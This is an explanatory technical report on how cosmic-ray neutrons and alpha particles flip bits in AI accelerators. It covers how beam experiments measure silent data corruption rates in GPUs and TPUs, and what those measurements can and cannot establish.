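# Measuring how often radiation-induced bit flips corrupt AI training and inference

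## How radiation flips bits, and what a corruption rate would have to measure

A soft error is a wrong bit or signal in an electronic circuit that leaves the circuit itself undamaged. For example, a memory cell might hold a 1 where the program wrote a 0, but the cell still works, and the next write to it replaces the wrong value. Natural radiation is the classic cause. Cosmic rays produce a low, steady flux of neutrons at ground level, and occasionally one of those neutrons causes a soft error in a chip.

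Radiation also strikes the chips that train and run AI models. Training computes a model's internal numbers from data, and inference uses the finished model to answer a request. Both require vast amounts of arithmetic, and a flipped bit can change the arithmetic without causing a crash or warning. Engineers have two main ways to study how often this happens. In a beam experiment, they put a working chip in an intense particle beam and count its errors. In fault injection, they deliberately change a value in a running program or a simulated chip and observe the effect. Whether the two methods together can establish how often AI outputs go wrong depends on the physics, the chip's design, and what counts as a wrong output.

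### From a cosmic ray to a flipped bit

A cosmic ray is a fast atomic nucleus, often a single proton, from elsewhere in the galaxy or beyond. When it hits the atmosphere, it sets off a cascade of millions or billions of secondary particles. *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*, a lecture by former IBM engineer Rauch, reports that neutrons dominate what reaches the ground. In New York City, about 13 neutrons above 10 million electronvolts (MeV) cross each square centimetre every hour, though this varies with altitude and location. NVIDIA introduced the H100 graphics processor (GPU) in 2022, and many AI companies bought it in bulk. It has 814 square millimetres of silicon, so at the New York rate about 106 of these neutrons pass through it every hour.

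Nearly all of the neutrons have no effect, because a neutron carries no electric charge and passes the electrons in the silicon without disturbing them. It matters only if it hits an atomic nucleus. In the collisions that cause most upsets, the neutron shatters the nucleus. In an example from Rauch, the neutron knocks two protons and two neutrons out of a silicon nucleus, and the unstable magnesium nucleus that remains then breaks up into a neutron, three helium nuclei and a carbon nucleus. Each charged fragment knocks electrons loose along its short track. If the track runs close to a transistor, the electric field there collects some of the freed charge, producing a brief pulse of current.

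The pulse flips a bit only if it delivers at least the critical charge, the smallest charge that changes that circuit's state. Chatterjee (2020), in *From MOSFETs to FinFETs*, cites simulations in which the critical charge of a flip-flop (a one-bit store inside the chip's logic) fell from 1.8 femtocoulombs in the 28-nanometre manufacturing generation to 0.9, the charge of roughly 5,600 electrons, in the 16-nanometre one. By Rauch's figure, a particle frees about 44 femtocoulombs for every MeV it loses in silicon, so a loss of 0.02 MeV in the right place is enough to flip the 16-nanometre flip-flop. The fragments of a shattered nucleus can carry far more energy than that, but upsets are rare because the nucleus has to break up within a few micrometres of a sensitive spot.

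*A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (Gomi, Sato and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual names for the pulse's two possible effects. If the pulse flips a stored bit, in a flip-flop or in SRAM (the fast memory on the chip itself), the result is a single-event upset. If it hits logic that stores nothing, it travels through the gates as a single-event transient and dies away harmlessly unless it reaches a storage element just as that element takes in a new value. Stored bits seem to be the main target. In the tests that Chatterjee reviews, circuits of the 16- and 7-nanometre generations showed no logic errors at clock speeds up to 1.2 gigahertz. This makes transients less of a concern but doesn't rule them out, because the tests used alpha particles and AI chips have since moved to newer processes. One strike can also flip several neighbouring cells, and engineers call it a multi-bit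 upset when two or more of the flipped bits belong to the same memory word.

Alpha particles, the other natural source, are helium nuclei emitted by traces of uranium and thorium in a chip's package or solder. They travel only 20 to 50 micrometres in silicon, so the contamination has to be very near the circuit. Because they are charged, they can free electrons without a nuclear collision. They caused the first ground-level soft errors that anyone explained. In 1978 May and Woods of Intel traced random failures in a memory chip to its ceramic lid. According to Rauch, the ceramic supplier's plant in Colorado had been using water contaminated by uranium mine tailings upstream. Manufacturers now buy low-alpha materials and check them, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

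The error rate per bit has fallen as transistors have shrunk. Smaller transistors have a lower critical charge, but a smaller cell is also harder to hit and collects less of the deposited charge. Because chips now hold more cells, Chatterjee concludes that the error rate per chip has stayed almost constant from one generation to the next, while the rate per system keeps climbing because systems contain more chips.

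### Outcomes and units

A fault inside a chip is masked if it has no effect on the program's output, for example because the program overwrites the flipped bit before reading it or rounds the difference away. A fault that ends in a crash, a hang or an error the system reports but cannot repair is a detected unrecoverable error (DUE). The outcome of most interest here is silent data corruption (SDC), a wrong result with no crash, flag or error message. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from the Open Compute Project, an industry body, that adds a separate class for faults the hardware detects and repairs.

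The literature uses these terms inconsistently. "Soft error" traditionally meant an upset caused by radiation, but *Hard Data on Soft Errors* (2009), a survey of errors in tens of thousands of GPUs, applies it to any transient fault, whatever the cause. This report uses the broader sense and adds "radiation-induced" where the cause matters. "Silent data corruption" describes a result, whatever its cause, so either a neutron or a worn-out transistor can produce it.

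*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) counts a silent data corruption (SDC) whenever any token, meaning a word or piece of a word, differs from the output of a fault-free run. This includes changes few users would mind, such as "large" instead of "big". Critical errors are SDCs that change the model's answer and not only the numbers behind it. They are much less common, and how many there are depends on who judges the answer.

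Reliability engineers express rates in FIT, for "failures in time": one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper from Meta, quotes an estimate of 50,000 FIT for radiation errors in an SRAM without error correction. Dividing a billion hours by 50,000 gives one error every 20,000 hours, or about two years and three months. A beam experiment does not produce FIT directly. It produces a cross-section, which is the number of errors observed divided by the number of particles received per square centimetre. The cross-section has the unit of an area, and one can picture it as the size of the target that the chip offers to a particle. Multiplied by the natural flux, it gives errors per hour:

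$$\text{FIT} = \text{cross-section} \times 13 \times 10^9$$

for a cross-section in square centimetres and the neutron flux of New York.

### What an AI chip contains, and what error correction covers

An accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. GPUs are the most common kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. The H100, for example, is a GPU with 80 gigabytes of bulk memory, held in stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. The processor itself has a shared cache of 50 megabytes and 132 processing blocks. The blocks contain smaller caches and, in total, about 33 megabytes of registers, the storage that feeds the arithmetic units directly. The most important arithmetic units for AI are the 528 "tensor cores", which multiply small matrices. Schedulers and other control circuits assign work to the blocks and control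 its timing.

Newer designs are larger but have the same parts. Rubin, the current generation NVIDIA describes, has 896 tensor cores, up to 288 gigabytes of stacked memory, and a central unit that assigns work. The TPUs described in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) differ mainly in that the compiler, rather than a cache, controls what data is in on-chip memory. Their matrix unit is a grid of multipliers and adders that numbers move through in step. The 2017 version had a 128-by-128 grid that completed 32,768 operations per clock cycle.

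An error-correcting code (ECC), a well-tried defence for memory, stores extra bits with each word so that the memory can repair one wrong bit and usually detect two. In the common arrangement that Rauch describes, 8 check bits accompany every 64 bits of data. The memory computes the check bits when it writes the word and again when it reads it. If the two sets differ, the pattern of differences shows which bit is wrong, or that two are. Errors of three or more bits can go undetected. In the H100, this kind of code covers the stacked memory, both levels of cache and the register files. NVIDIA has also added a containment feature to its recent GPUs for errors that ECC detects but cannot repair, intended to keep them from disrupting unaffected programs.

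Everything on that list is memory. It doesn't include the arithmetic units, the flip-flops that hold values between steps of a calculation, or the schedulers. Some of these have simpler checks, such as a parity bit, but Tung and colleagues point out that faults in unprotected logic still lead to silent corruption, and a fault in a scheduler can spoil many results at once. ECC also can't catch a value that was already wrong when it reached the memory, because the memory computes check bits for the wrong value, which then passes the check. So a count of upset memory cells would greatly overstate the danger to a chip with ECC, but even a chip with ECC in all its memories can still produce corrupted results.

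### One flipped bit in a matrix multiplication

A neural network is mostly a sequence of matrix multiplications. Each layer turns a list of numbers, called activations, into a new list. To compute each number in the new list, the chip multiplies every activation by a weight (a number set during training) and adds up the products. It then applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. Large language models do this with billions of weights for each token they produce.

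When a chip adds up thousands of products, a small error in one of them barely changes the total, but a huge error dominates it. Whether a flipped bit causes a small or a huge error depends on the format used to store the numbers.

Many AI chips use bfloat16, a 16-bit format from Google. One bit holds the sign, 8 bits hold an exponent and 7 bits hold a fraction. With the sign bit s, the exponent e read as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the fraction f read as a whole number from 0 to 127, the value of an ordinary number is

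$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1 + f/128)$$

The number 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 and f = 0. In binary the exponent is 01111110. Flipping a single bit gives results like these:

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

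In the last row, the flip raises the exponent from 126 to 254, which turns 2⁻¹ into 2¹²⁷. It is the only one of the sixteen possible flips that produces a magnitude greater than 1. The effects of the other fifteen range from imperceptible to substantial, but none would dominate a sum of ordinary terms. The effect of the last row's flip depends on the starting value: it turns 1.0 into the code for infinity and 3.0 into a number that is effectively zero.

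The effect of a flip also depends on the number format. Google gave bfloat16 a long exponent because, as Jouppi and colleagues explain, range mattered more than precision for neural networks. The older 16-bit format, FP16, has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. Flipping its highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is more than thirty orders of magnitude smaller than the result of the same flip in bfloat16. A statement such as "one flip in so many corrupts the output" therefore means little without the number format, the bit position and the values the model was handling at the time.

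### The chain, and five premises

A rate of corrupted AI outputs has to combine three quantities: how often faults arise, how often a fault reaches the output, and how often the change in the output matters. These differ from one part of the chip to another, so the full rate is a sum over the parts:

$$R = \sum_i \lambda_i \, v_i \, c_i$$

Here λ is the rate at which radiation causes faults in part *i*, v (the vulnerability factor) is the share of those faults that lead to an error in the output, and c is the share of those errors that are critical. A part contributes nothing if any of its factors is zero, as with a memory that has a high λ but perfect ECC.

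The two experimental methods measure different parts of this formula. A beam experiment detects only errors that surface, so it measures the product of λ and v, with little indication of which part of the chip the error came from. In fault injection, the experimenter creates the fault, so the method can estimate v and c but not λ. Deliberate bit-flip attacks on AI models, a separate field of research, target the bits that do the most damage, so they don't show how often those bits flip naturally.

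Anyone who claims to have measured the whole chain relies on five premises.

1. *Error rates in a beam scale to natural radiation.* The neutron beams in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) were 10,000 to 10 million times as intense as the flux at sea level, so that an hour of testing stood for anything between about one year and about 1,100 years of natural exposure. To convert the counts one divides by the beam's dose and multiplies by the natural flux. Rauch, who had run such tests at IBM, nevertheless calls it unclear how to scale properly from either neutron or proton beams. The test standard from JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body, accepts the method for cosmic rays but rules it out for alpha particles, and warns that it may not apply to devices that are more than arrays of memory. An AI accelerator is such a device. The alpha share need not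 be small, either: in one projection that Rauch shows for an SRAM, the ceramic and solder account for 1,600 of 1,900 FIT per megabit.

2. *Injected faults resemble real ones.* Every injection rests on a fault model, an assumption about what a fault looks like, such as one flipped bit in one register. If real strikes more often leave several wrong bits, or wrong values scattered over a whole matrix, then the vulnerability factors describe faults that seldom occur.

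3. *The sampled faults represent the whole run.* The H100's registers alone hold about 277 million bits, and each could flip in any of the billion or more clock cycles in a second. No campaign can try more than a sliver of these. A random sample can still give a good estimate, as an opinion poll does, provided it draws from the right population. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of fault injection in language models, stresses how hard that is when the places to inject differ from model to model and inference runs through several coupled stages.

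4. *A corrupted output can be told from a normal one.* The usual test is to compare the output with that of a reference run, a run of the same program without faults. But language models often give different outputs on identical inputs with no fault present, because the software picks tokens at random or because parallel hardware adds numbers in a varying order and rounds them differently. Experimenters can switch much of this off. Google's training supercomputers require strict repeatability, partly in order to expose failures. A system that serves the public may offer no such fixed point, and even where the comparison is exact it detects a difference, which is not yet a critical error.

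5. *A rate for one chip carries over to a fleet in which other causes are at work.* The multiplication itself is easy. A chip with a rate of 1,000 FIT would fail once in 114 years, and a full installation of 9,216 of Google's latest training chips, at the same rate per chip, would see a failure every four and a half days. But the product describes radiation alone. Earlier research on silent errors, as the Meta paper observes, treated them as transient and radiation-driven, whereas Jouppi and colleagues trace silent corruption in compute logic to marginal manufacturing defects and ageing silicon. An operator who finds a wrong result in a data centre usually finds no label on it, so a count of corruptions in the field cannot simply confirm or refute a rate from a beam.

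## Counting errors in a particle beam

A chip can run for a century or more without a radiation-induced error, so researchers can't measure its error rate by watching it run normally. They put it in a particle beam instead, where particles arrive much faster. Two neutron sources recur in studies of AI hardware: ChipIR, at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England, and LANSCE, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Both fire protons at a heavy-metal target, releasing neutrons with a spread of energies similar to that of atmospheric neutrons. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) used both for *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, with a flux of about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. That is almost a billion times the natural flux at sea level in New York, which is about 13 per square centimetre per hour,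 so one minute in the beam delivers as many neutrons as some 1,840 years there.

### Running a program in the beam

Experimenters run a program once without radiation and store its output as the correct result. They then repeat the program for hours on a chip in the beam, while another computer compares every output with the stored one. For example, in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) put four Coral Edge TPUs, small Google chips that run image-recognition models on about 2 watts, in the ChipIR beam. Each was connected to a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) outside the beam, which sent it images, received the model's scores for the possible classes, and logged any difference from the stored scores. Because the beam didn't hit the Pi, the experimenters could attribute the differences to the TPU.

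A strike can also crash the program or the whole machine. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used two watchdogs, a program that killed and relaunched the test if it stopped responding for too long and a network-controlled switch that cut and restored the host computer's power if the computer stopped responding. *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (2021) describes a similar set-up that also read the GPU's last recorded error before closing a crashed process. Time spent on restarts doesn't count as testing. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested each neural network in the beam for at least 24 hours, not counting set-up, checking and recovery.

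The beam's width determines which parts of the hardware it hits. For an older GPU, the K40, the same group used a spot 2 centimetres across, small enough to miss the memory chips elsewhere on the board. They couldn't do this with the V100, whose memory is too close to the processor, so they tested that GPU only with ECC on. Any accelerator with stacked memory in its package, including the H100 and current TPUs, has the same problem.

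Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, tested a small neural-network accelerator on a reprogrammable chip under two beam widths. All nine failures began under the wider beam, which also covered the board's memory. Radiation hitting the memory may have caused the failures, but so may the board's accumulated exposure, which was lower during the narrow-beam tests because they came first. The researchers therefore declined to name a cause.

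The beam must be weak enough that a program is rarely struck twice in one run. Double strikes almost never happen in nature, so an experiment with many of them would record combinations of faults that hardly ever occur in practice. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore kept the rate below one observed error per 1,000 executions. If errors arrive independently at that rate, only about one faulty run in 2,000 contains a second error. The limit applies only to errors that reach the output. Masked faults, which do not, are more common, and a few may still coincide with a visible error.

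A good protocol also needs runs with the beam off. In *Response of HPC hardware to neutron radiation at the dawn of exascale*, Bustos, Rubio-Montero and colleagues placed servers next to two radioactive neutron sources in Madrid between 2020 and 2022. Three NVIDIA GPUs repeatedly trained a small image classifier in runs of about five minutes, and the experimenters compared each learning curve with that of a reference run. The V100 and the T4 produced no silent errors, but the A100 produced 45 in about 52 hours. When they ran the A100 without a source, about the same share of its runs went wrong. They concluded that the radiation had not triggered the errors, although the control runs came last, so earlier exposure might have permanently damaged the chip. They still convert the 45 errors into a cross-section and into expected times between silent errors for several supercomputers, but the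 control runs give little reason to trust those numbers.

### From a count to a rate

JESD89, the JEDEC standard mentioned earlier, contains the chip industry's rules for converting error counts into error rates. It specifies separate tests for cosmic rays, using a particle beam, and for alpha particles, using a radioactive source close to the bare chip. It also covers unaccelerated tests, in which a large number of chips are left exposed to natural background radiation. The New York reference flux comes from the same standard.

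Suppose a chip makes ten errors in one hour at ChipIR. In that hour it receives 12.6 billion neutrons per square centimetre, so its cross-section is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. The formula in the previous section then gives a rate of about 10 FIT, or one error in roughly 11,000 years. For a memory, testers also divide by its size in megabits. In *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam*, a 2024 talk about NVIDIA's own tests, Gupta, Lo and Callegari say that testers must count events rather than wrong bits, because a single strike can flip several bits.

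FIT is a rate per hour, but users of a program may care more about the rate per run. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) therefore converts FIT into "mean executions between failures", which is the mean time between failures divided by the time one execution takes. A chip with more errors per hour can still average more executions between failures if it runs the program fast enough.

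Every count carries a statistical uncertainty. Particle strikes are independent of one another, so the number of errors in a fixed exposure follows a Poisson distribution. A count of *n* typically varies by about the square root of *n* between repeated tests. The 95% interval for the expected number of errors runs from 81 to 122 if the test records 100 errors, but from 0.24 to 7.2 if it records only two, so the upper limit is thirty times the lower. Coelho and colleagues collected at least 100 events for each of their small test programs, which keeps the statistical error to about 20%.

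A count of zero also has an interval. If the expected number of errors is μ, the chance of seeing none is

$$P(0) = e^{-\mu}$$

The probability of seeing no errors falls to 5% when the expected number, μ, is 3.0. A test without errors therefore sets a 95% upper limit on the cross-section of three divided by the number of particles received per square centimetre. Memon and colleagues use this rule. Their narrow beam caused no silent corruption in 16.4 billion protons per square centimetre, which puts the cross-section below 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. The wider beam caused two silent corruptions, which gives an estimate of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. This estimate is within the narrow beam's limit, so the difference in silent errors between the two beams could easily be chance.

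The same experiment raises a less obvious question about what to count as one error. The accelerator was classifying pictures from a set of ten, and in one block of 100 it got the first 61 right. It then classified each of the remaining 39 as a bird, although the set contained no birds. The program kept running and returned an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and the operating system logged nothing relevant. The wrong answers stopped only because the experimenters reloaded the accelerator after every block, so 39 is a minimum.

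Memon and colleagues count these wrong answers as one event, since one corrupted state probably produced them all. Counting each wrong answer separately would have turned their two events into 42 and made the Poisson interval meaningless, because the answers were not independent. Their checker recorded only the winning class, whereas Coelho and colleagues compared all the scores and so also caught errors that left the winner unchanged. The two studies' cross-sections for "silent data corruption" therefore aren't directly comparable.

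### Google's proton test of a TPU

Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Trillium TPU, a data-centre AI chip, with its host server and published absolute figures in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. They used protons because the plan was to put such chips in orbit, where protons are the main source of radiation. They call the results the first published for a device of this kind.

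The beam came from a cyclotron, a circular particle accelerator, at the University of California, Davis. The protons left the cyclotron with an energy of 67 MeV, in a beam 8 centimetres wide that covered the processor and its stacked memory. A large heatsink blocked the beam from above, so the experimenters irradiated the chip from below, through about a millimetre of aluminium chassis, a second heatsink and the circuit board.

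The experimenters ran three kinds of workload. Memory tests wrote patterns to the stacked memory and read them back, logging any errors and continuing. Compute tests kept the arithmetic units busy with little memory traffic. The end-to-end test ran a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The compute and end-to-end tests stopped at the first significant error, and the experimenters recorded the radiation dose up to that point. They give doses in rad, a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram of material. In this beam, one rad in silicon corresponded to about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre.

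| Error in the TPU | Average dose per event | Cross-section per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Silent corruption in end-to-end transformer runs | 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on the workload | 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² |
| Memory error that ECC detected but could not repair | 44 rad (203 events) | 3 × 10⁻⁹ cm² |
| System crash | 5,000 rad | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ cm² |

Silent corruption was the most frequent of the three, about 300 times as frequent as crashes. The GPUs tested by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, by contrast, crashed more often than they gave wrong results. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues trace the silent errors to the TPU's logic and on-chip SRAM, because data sometimes came out wrong when the stacked memory had reported no error. The host server was more prone to crash than the TPU, with its processor causing a crash about once per 450 rad and its memory about once per 400 rad.

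They also looked for lasting damage. The stacked memory began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rad, well above the 750 rad they expect over five years in orbit. Everything else still worked at 15,000 rad, the highest dose they gave a single chip.

The orbital error rate follows from two of these numbers. Behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, standard software for modelling space radiation predicts about 150 rad a year. At 17 rad per silent error, the middle of the measured range, this gives

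$$\frac{150 \text{ rad per year}}{17 \text{ rad per event}} \approx 8.8 \text{ events per chip-year}$$

or one event about every six weeks. A year has 31.6 million seconds. If the chip performs one inference per second, that makes one event per 3.6 million inferences, and the ends of the measured range give 3.0 and 4.2 million. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put it "on the order of 1 per 3 million inferences" and consider this probably acceptable.

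The result depends on the assumed speed of one inference per second. A chip that performs 100 a second would still have nine events a year, but that would be one in 360 million inferences. The calculation also assumes that each event spoils only one inference. As the bird episode showed, a corrupted state can persist, and because Google's end-to-end test stopped at the first significant error, it did not measure how often the next inference would also have been wrong. On the other hand, many of the recorded events may have been harmless to a user, because the test counted wrong outputs, which do not always lead to wrong answers.

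With 203 memory errors, the average dose per error can be estimated at between about 38 and 51 rad. The paper gives an average dose of 17 rad for silent errors but doesn't say how many there were, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty in that average.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues limit their conclusion to inference. They call undetected bit flips a particular concern in training, and say that the effect of bit flips on training jobs and the value of countermeasures need further study. The error rate for inference isn't enough to judge that effect, because an error during training may enter the weights and affect everything the model computes afterwards.

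Google's cross-section can also be used to make a rough estimate of the error rate at ground level, though the paper does not do so. If fast neutrons at sea level upset the chip as readily as protons in the beam, the rate of silent corruption would be about 80 to 120 FIT, or one event per chip every 1,000 to 1,500 years, roughly. The order of magnitude is plausible because fast protons and neutrons break up silicon nuclei in similar ways. But the estimate leaves out alpha particles, and Rauch's doubts about scaling from beams fully apply to it.

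### Transformers in the neutron beam

The Coral experiment at ChipIR shows more about which errors matter. Coelho and colleagues tested six vision transformers, models that cut a picture into patches and use attention to relate each patch to all the others. They tested 18 configurations, including smaller programs that ran parts of a model, for more than 266 hours. By their own flux figures, this equals 258 billion hours of natural exposure, or about 29 million years, although they report it as 258 billion years.

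An attention layer runs several "heads" in parallel. The standard model with 16 heads had 5.3 times the silent error rate of the one with eight. Its heads were also larger, but Coelho and colleagues found similar error rates when they tested single heads of the two sizes, so they attribute the difference to the number of heads. Another model with eight heads had the lowest rate of the six. It prepared its patches by convolution, which slides a filter across the image so that neighbouring patches share information.

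Few of the errors changed the model's classification, and when they did, the correct class remained among the top five. Coelho and colleagues ran individual stages of the model in the beam, saved the corrupted outputs, and later fed them into the complete model to find out which stages produced the damaging errors. Most errors arose in the transformer layers, which do most of the computation, but these rarely changed the classification. Errors in the first stage, which turns the picture into patches, changed it in about 15% of cases for the smaller standard model and 20% for the larger.

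These results are hard to apply to a data-centre chip. The Coral TPU works with 8-bit integers, so a flipped bit in a stored value can't produce a number near 10³⁸, as it can in bfloat16. Its input buffers have no error protection. It also crashed much less often than it gave wrong results, partly because its driver software ran on the Raspberry Pi, which was outside the beam.

Further studies cover GPUs and other kinds of particle. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* reports more than 70 hours of neutron-beam tests on 12 vision transformers, run on two generations of NVIDIA GPU. The beam was useful because detailed simulations of models this large can take years to yield enough errors. Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, exposed TPUs to neutrons, protons and heavy ions. They estimate that the total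 exposure was equivalent to 104 million years of natural radiation on Earth and more than 1,000 years of space missions. Tonetto, Pimenta and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Misprediction*, trace how errors on Earth and in orbit spread through systolic arrays, the grids of multipliers central to a TPU.

For its own products, NVIDIA instead irradiates special test chips, which are made in the same manufacturing process as a future product and contain little more than SRAM and flip-flops. Gupta and colleagues considered putting a complete PC with a GPU in the beam, but that set-up is complex, and a very high flux makes the surrounding components fail. They load a known pattern of ones and zeros into a test chip, leave it in the beam for five minutes, read the pattern back and count the changes. They repeat this with other patterns and voltages for ten hours or more, on four chips at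 once.

Such a test measures λ, the rate of faults, almost in isolation, whereas a test of a working accelerator measures only the product of λ and v. The NVIDIA method is more precise, and it can reveal weaknesses in a circuit before the product exists. In one process, for example, flip-flops flipped far less often when they all held zeros, and the engineers traced this to a design detail. But we can't use the results to calculate a language model's error rate unless we also know how the finished GPU uses its millions of cells and which of them ECC protects.

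### How well a beam stands in for natural radiation

All of these rates depend on the assumption that errors scale with the number of particles, so that a minute in the beam is equivalent to 1,840 years outside it. Gupta and colleagues made three trips to ChipIR in seven years, tested eight designs, and found that control experiments agreed from trip to trip, which is direct evidence for part of this assumption. But when they used an attenuator to cut the flux tenfold, the FIT rate was much higher than they expected, and they list this as an unsolved problem.

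Their slides give a tenfold drop as the expected result, which is puzzling. The number of errors should fall tenfold, but the FIT rate should stay the same because the errors are divided by a smaller dose. The mismatch may therefore come from how they recorded the dose, or the attenuator may have changed the mix of neutron energies. Until someone explains the mismatch, it is a concern for a method that extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude.

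The energy of the particles matters as well as their number. At ChipIR, Gupta and colleagues multiply the dose by 1.84 to include neutrons below 10 MeV, so counting these neutrons in the beam's dose but not in the natural flux, or the reverse, gives an error of almost a factor of two. These slower neutrons are also becoming more relevant because newer circuits need less charge to flip, and Gupta and colleagues ask for better ways to study them. The radioactive sources in Madrid emit mostly neutrons of a few MeV and lack the fast neutrons that cause many of the upsets in nature. Bustos and colleagues therefore compare their results only with the natural flux between 1 and 10 MeV, and expect the true time between failures to be shorter than their estimate.

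A neutron beam does not reproduce the alpha particles that come from a chip's own package, so JESD89 has a separate test for them. Very slow neutrons also complicate the count, because they can react with boron in some chips and their number depends on nearby concrete and water. In a beam room they bounce off the surroundings and can disturb the test equipment, so Gupta and colleagues kept their electronics in a box made of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons well. An error count from a fast-neutron beam does not measure how many slow neutrons would reach a chip near the cooling water in a particular data centre.

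The protons in Google's test had to pass through the second heatsink to reach the chip. They could travel about 18 millimetres through aluminium or 6.5 through copper, and film placed behind the assembly confirmed that most of them reached the chip. However, they arrived slower and with a wider spread of energies, along with secondary particles from collisions in the metal. A slower proton deposits more energy per millimetre, so fewer protons deliver the same dose in rad. Google's conversion of 7.9 million protons per rad fits protons near their full energy, so it may overcount the protons that reached the chip, and the true cross-section may be somewhat larger than the published one.

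The orbital estimate doesn't need this conversion because it uses doses throughout, but it assumes that a rad in orbit is equivalent to a rad in the beam. That is true for slow damage to the chip, which builds up with the total energy absorbed, but bit flips depend on individual particles. Part of the dose in orbit comes from galactic cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei. These leave much denser tracks than protons do, and the proton beam contained none of them. The estimate also depends on the shielding, because aluminium thinner than 10 millimetres would let more particles through.

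Altitude and location also have a large effect on upset rates at ground level. For the range from 1 to 10 MeV, Bustos and colleagues calculate a natural flux of 2.4 neutrons per square centimetre per hour in Santa Clara, California, and 13.4 in Salt Lake City, at 1,300 metres. The same GPU would therefore suffer more than five times as many upsets in Salt Lake City. A thick concrete roof can change the flux further. A single FIT rate for a type of chip is best read as a rate for New York and adjusted for where the chip runs.

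### Few chips and hidden units

The error bars in these studies reflect random variation in the number of errors counted, but not differences between chips of the same type. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* reports irradiating a single K40 for about fifteen hours, and attributes its wide error bars to this. Testing several GPUs in parallel would have produced more errors in the same time and given some idea of how much chips vary. The experimenters used two facilities and calibrated the results against a common test with a known error rate before combining them. This was a sensible precaution, and it suggests the raw figures were not interchangeable.

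Ordinary record-keeping can introduce more error than uncertainty about the beam's strength. Memon and colleagues knew the strength of their beam to within 3%, but operators had recorded the start and end times of some tests only to the minute. For the shortest run, this made the exposure uncertain by 62%. Detailed results were also lost for 30 of the 92 blocks, mostly at the two higher energies, where the silent errors occurred.

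Commercial secrecy is a further obstacle with GPUs. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues publish their rates only relative to one of the tested configurations, "to not reveal business-sensitive information". *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* also gives only relative rates, and Gupta and colleagues identify NVIDIA's manufacturing processes only as Node A and Node B. An engineer can use relative rates to tell whether one number format is safer than another, but not to work out how often a given GPU corrupts a result, because that requires the missing scale factor.

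Some of the underlying data are public, however. In September 2023, ChipIR released the raw data from *Comparison of Fault Injection and Beam Experiments on GPUs* (Rech, Fernandes Dos Santos and Libano, 2020), a project that compared measured error rates with predictions from fault injection. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kumas Sastry Hari and colleagues, 2021) made the same kind of comparison. Google's TPU paper is more open than most because it gives cross-sections in square centimetres.

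### Accelerators in orbit

A test under natural radiation would avoid the problems of scaling beam results. Laboratories on mountains test memories this way, running gigabits of SRAM for months or years and counting upsets. This is hardly practical for an AI accelerator, because at 100 FIT, the order of magnitude that Google's cross-section suggests at ground level, it would take about 114,000 chip-years to count 100 silent errors.

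Measuring the error rate in orbit to within about 20% would take about eleven chip-years at Google's estimate of nine events per chip-year, so a dozen TPUs could do it within a year. They would have to repeat computations with known results at least part of the time, and the satellite would need to record the radiation that reached them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues plan prototype missions but have so far published results only from ground tests. Their design study describes a cluster of 81 satellites at an altitude of 650 kilometres.

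Other companies have announced much larger projects. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) reports that SpaceX applied in February 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Van Berkel rules out radiation-hardened processors because they cost more, perform worse and are several manufacturing generations behind. The accelerators would therefore be similar to those on the ground, and their error records would be relevant to both. He expects error-correcting codes (ECC), or detection and recovery, to handle the bit flips. ECC alone would not have been enough in Google's test, where most of the soft errors came from logic and on-chip SRAM and triggered no alert.

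*AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists SpaceX, Google and the start-up Starcloud, which is developing satellites with GPUs, and describes large orbital data centres as visions or reported plans. Smaller computers have already run AI programs in orbit, including models that discard cloudy pictures before a satellite transmits them. Li and colleagues report on experiments with two satellites of their own, but these concern heat, power, software updates and recovery from interruptions, and don't yield a rate of silent corruption. A flight that measured this rate would mainly test Google's orbital estimate, because the particles in orbit are mostly protons. The result would still have to be converted to apply to neutrons at sea level.

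## Injecting faults in software and in simulated chips

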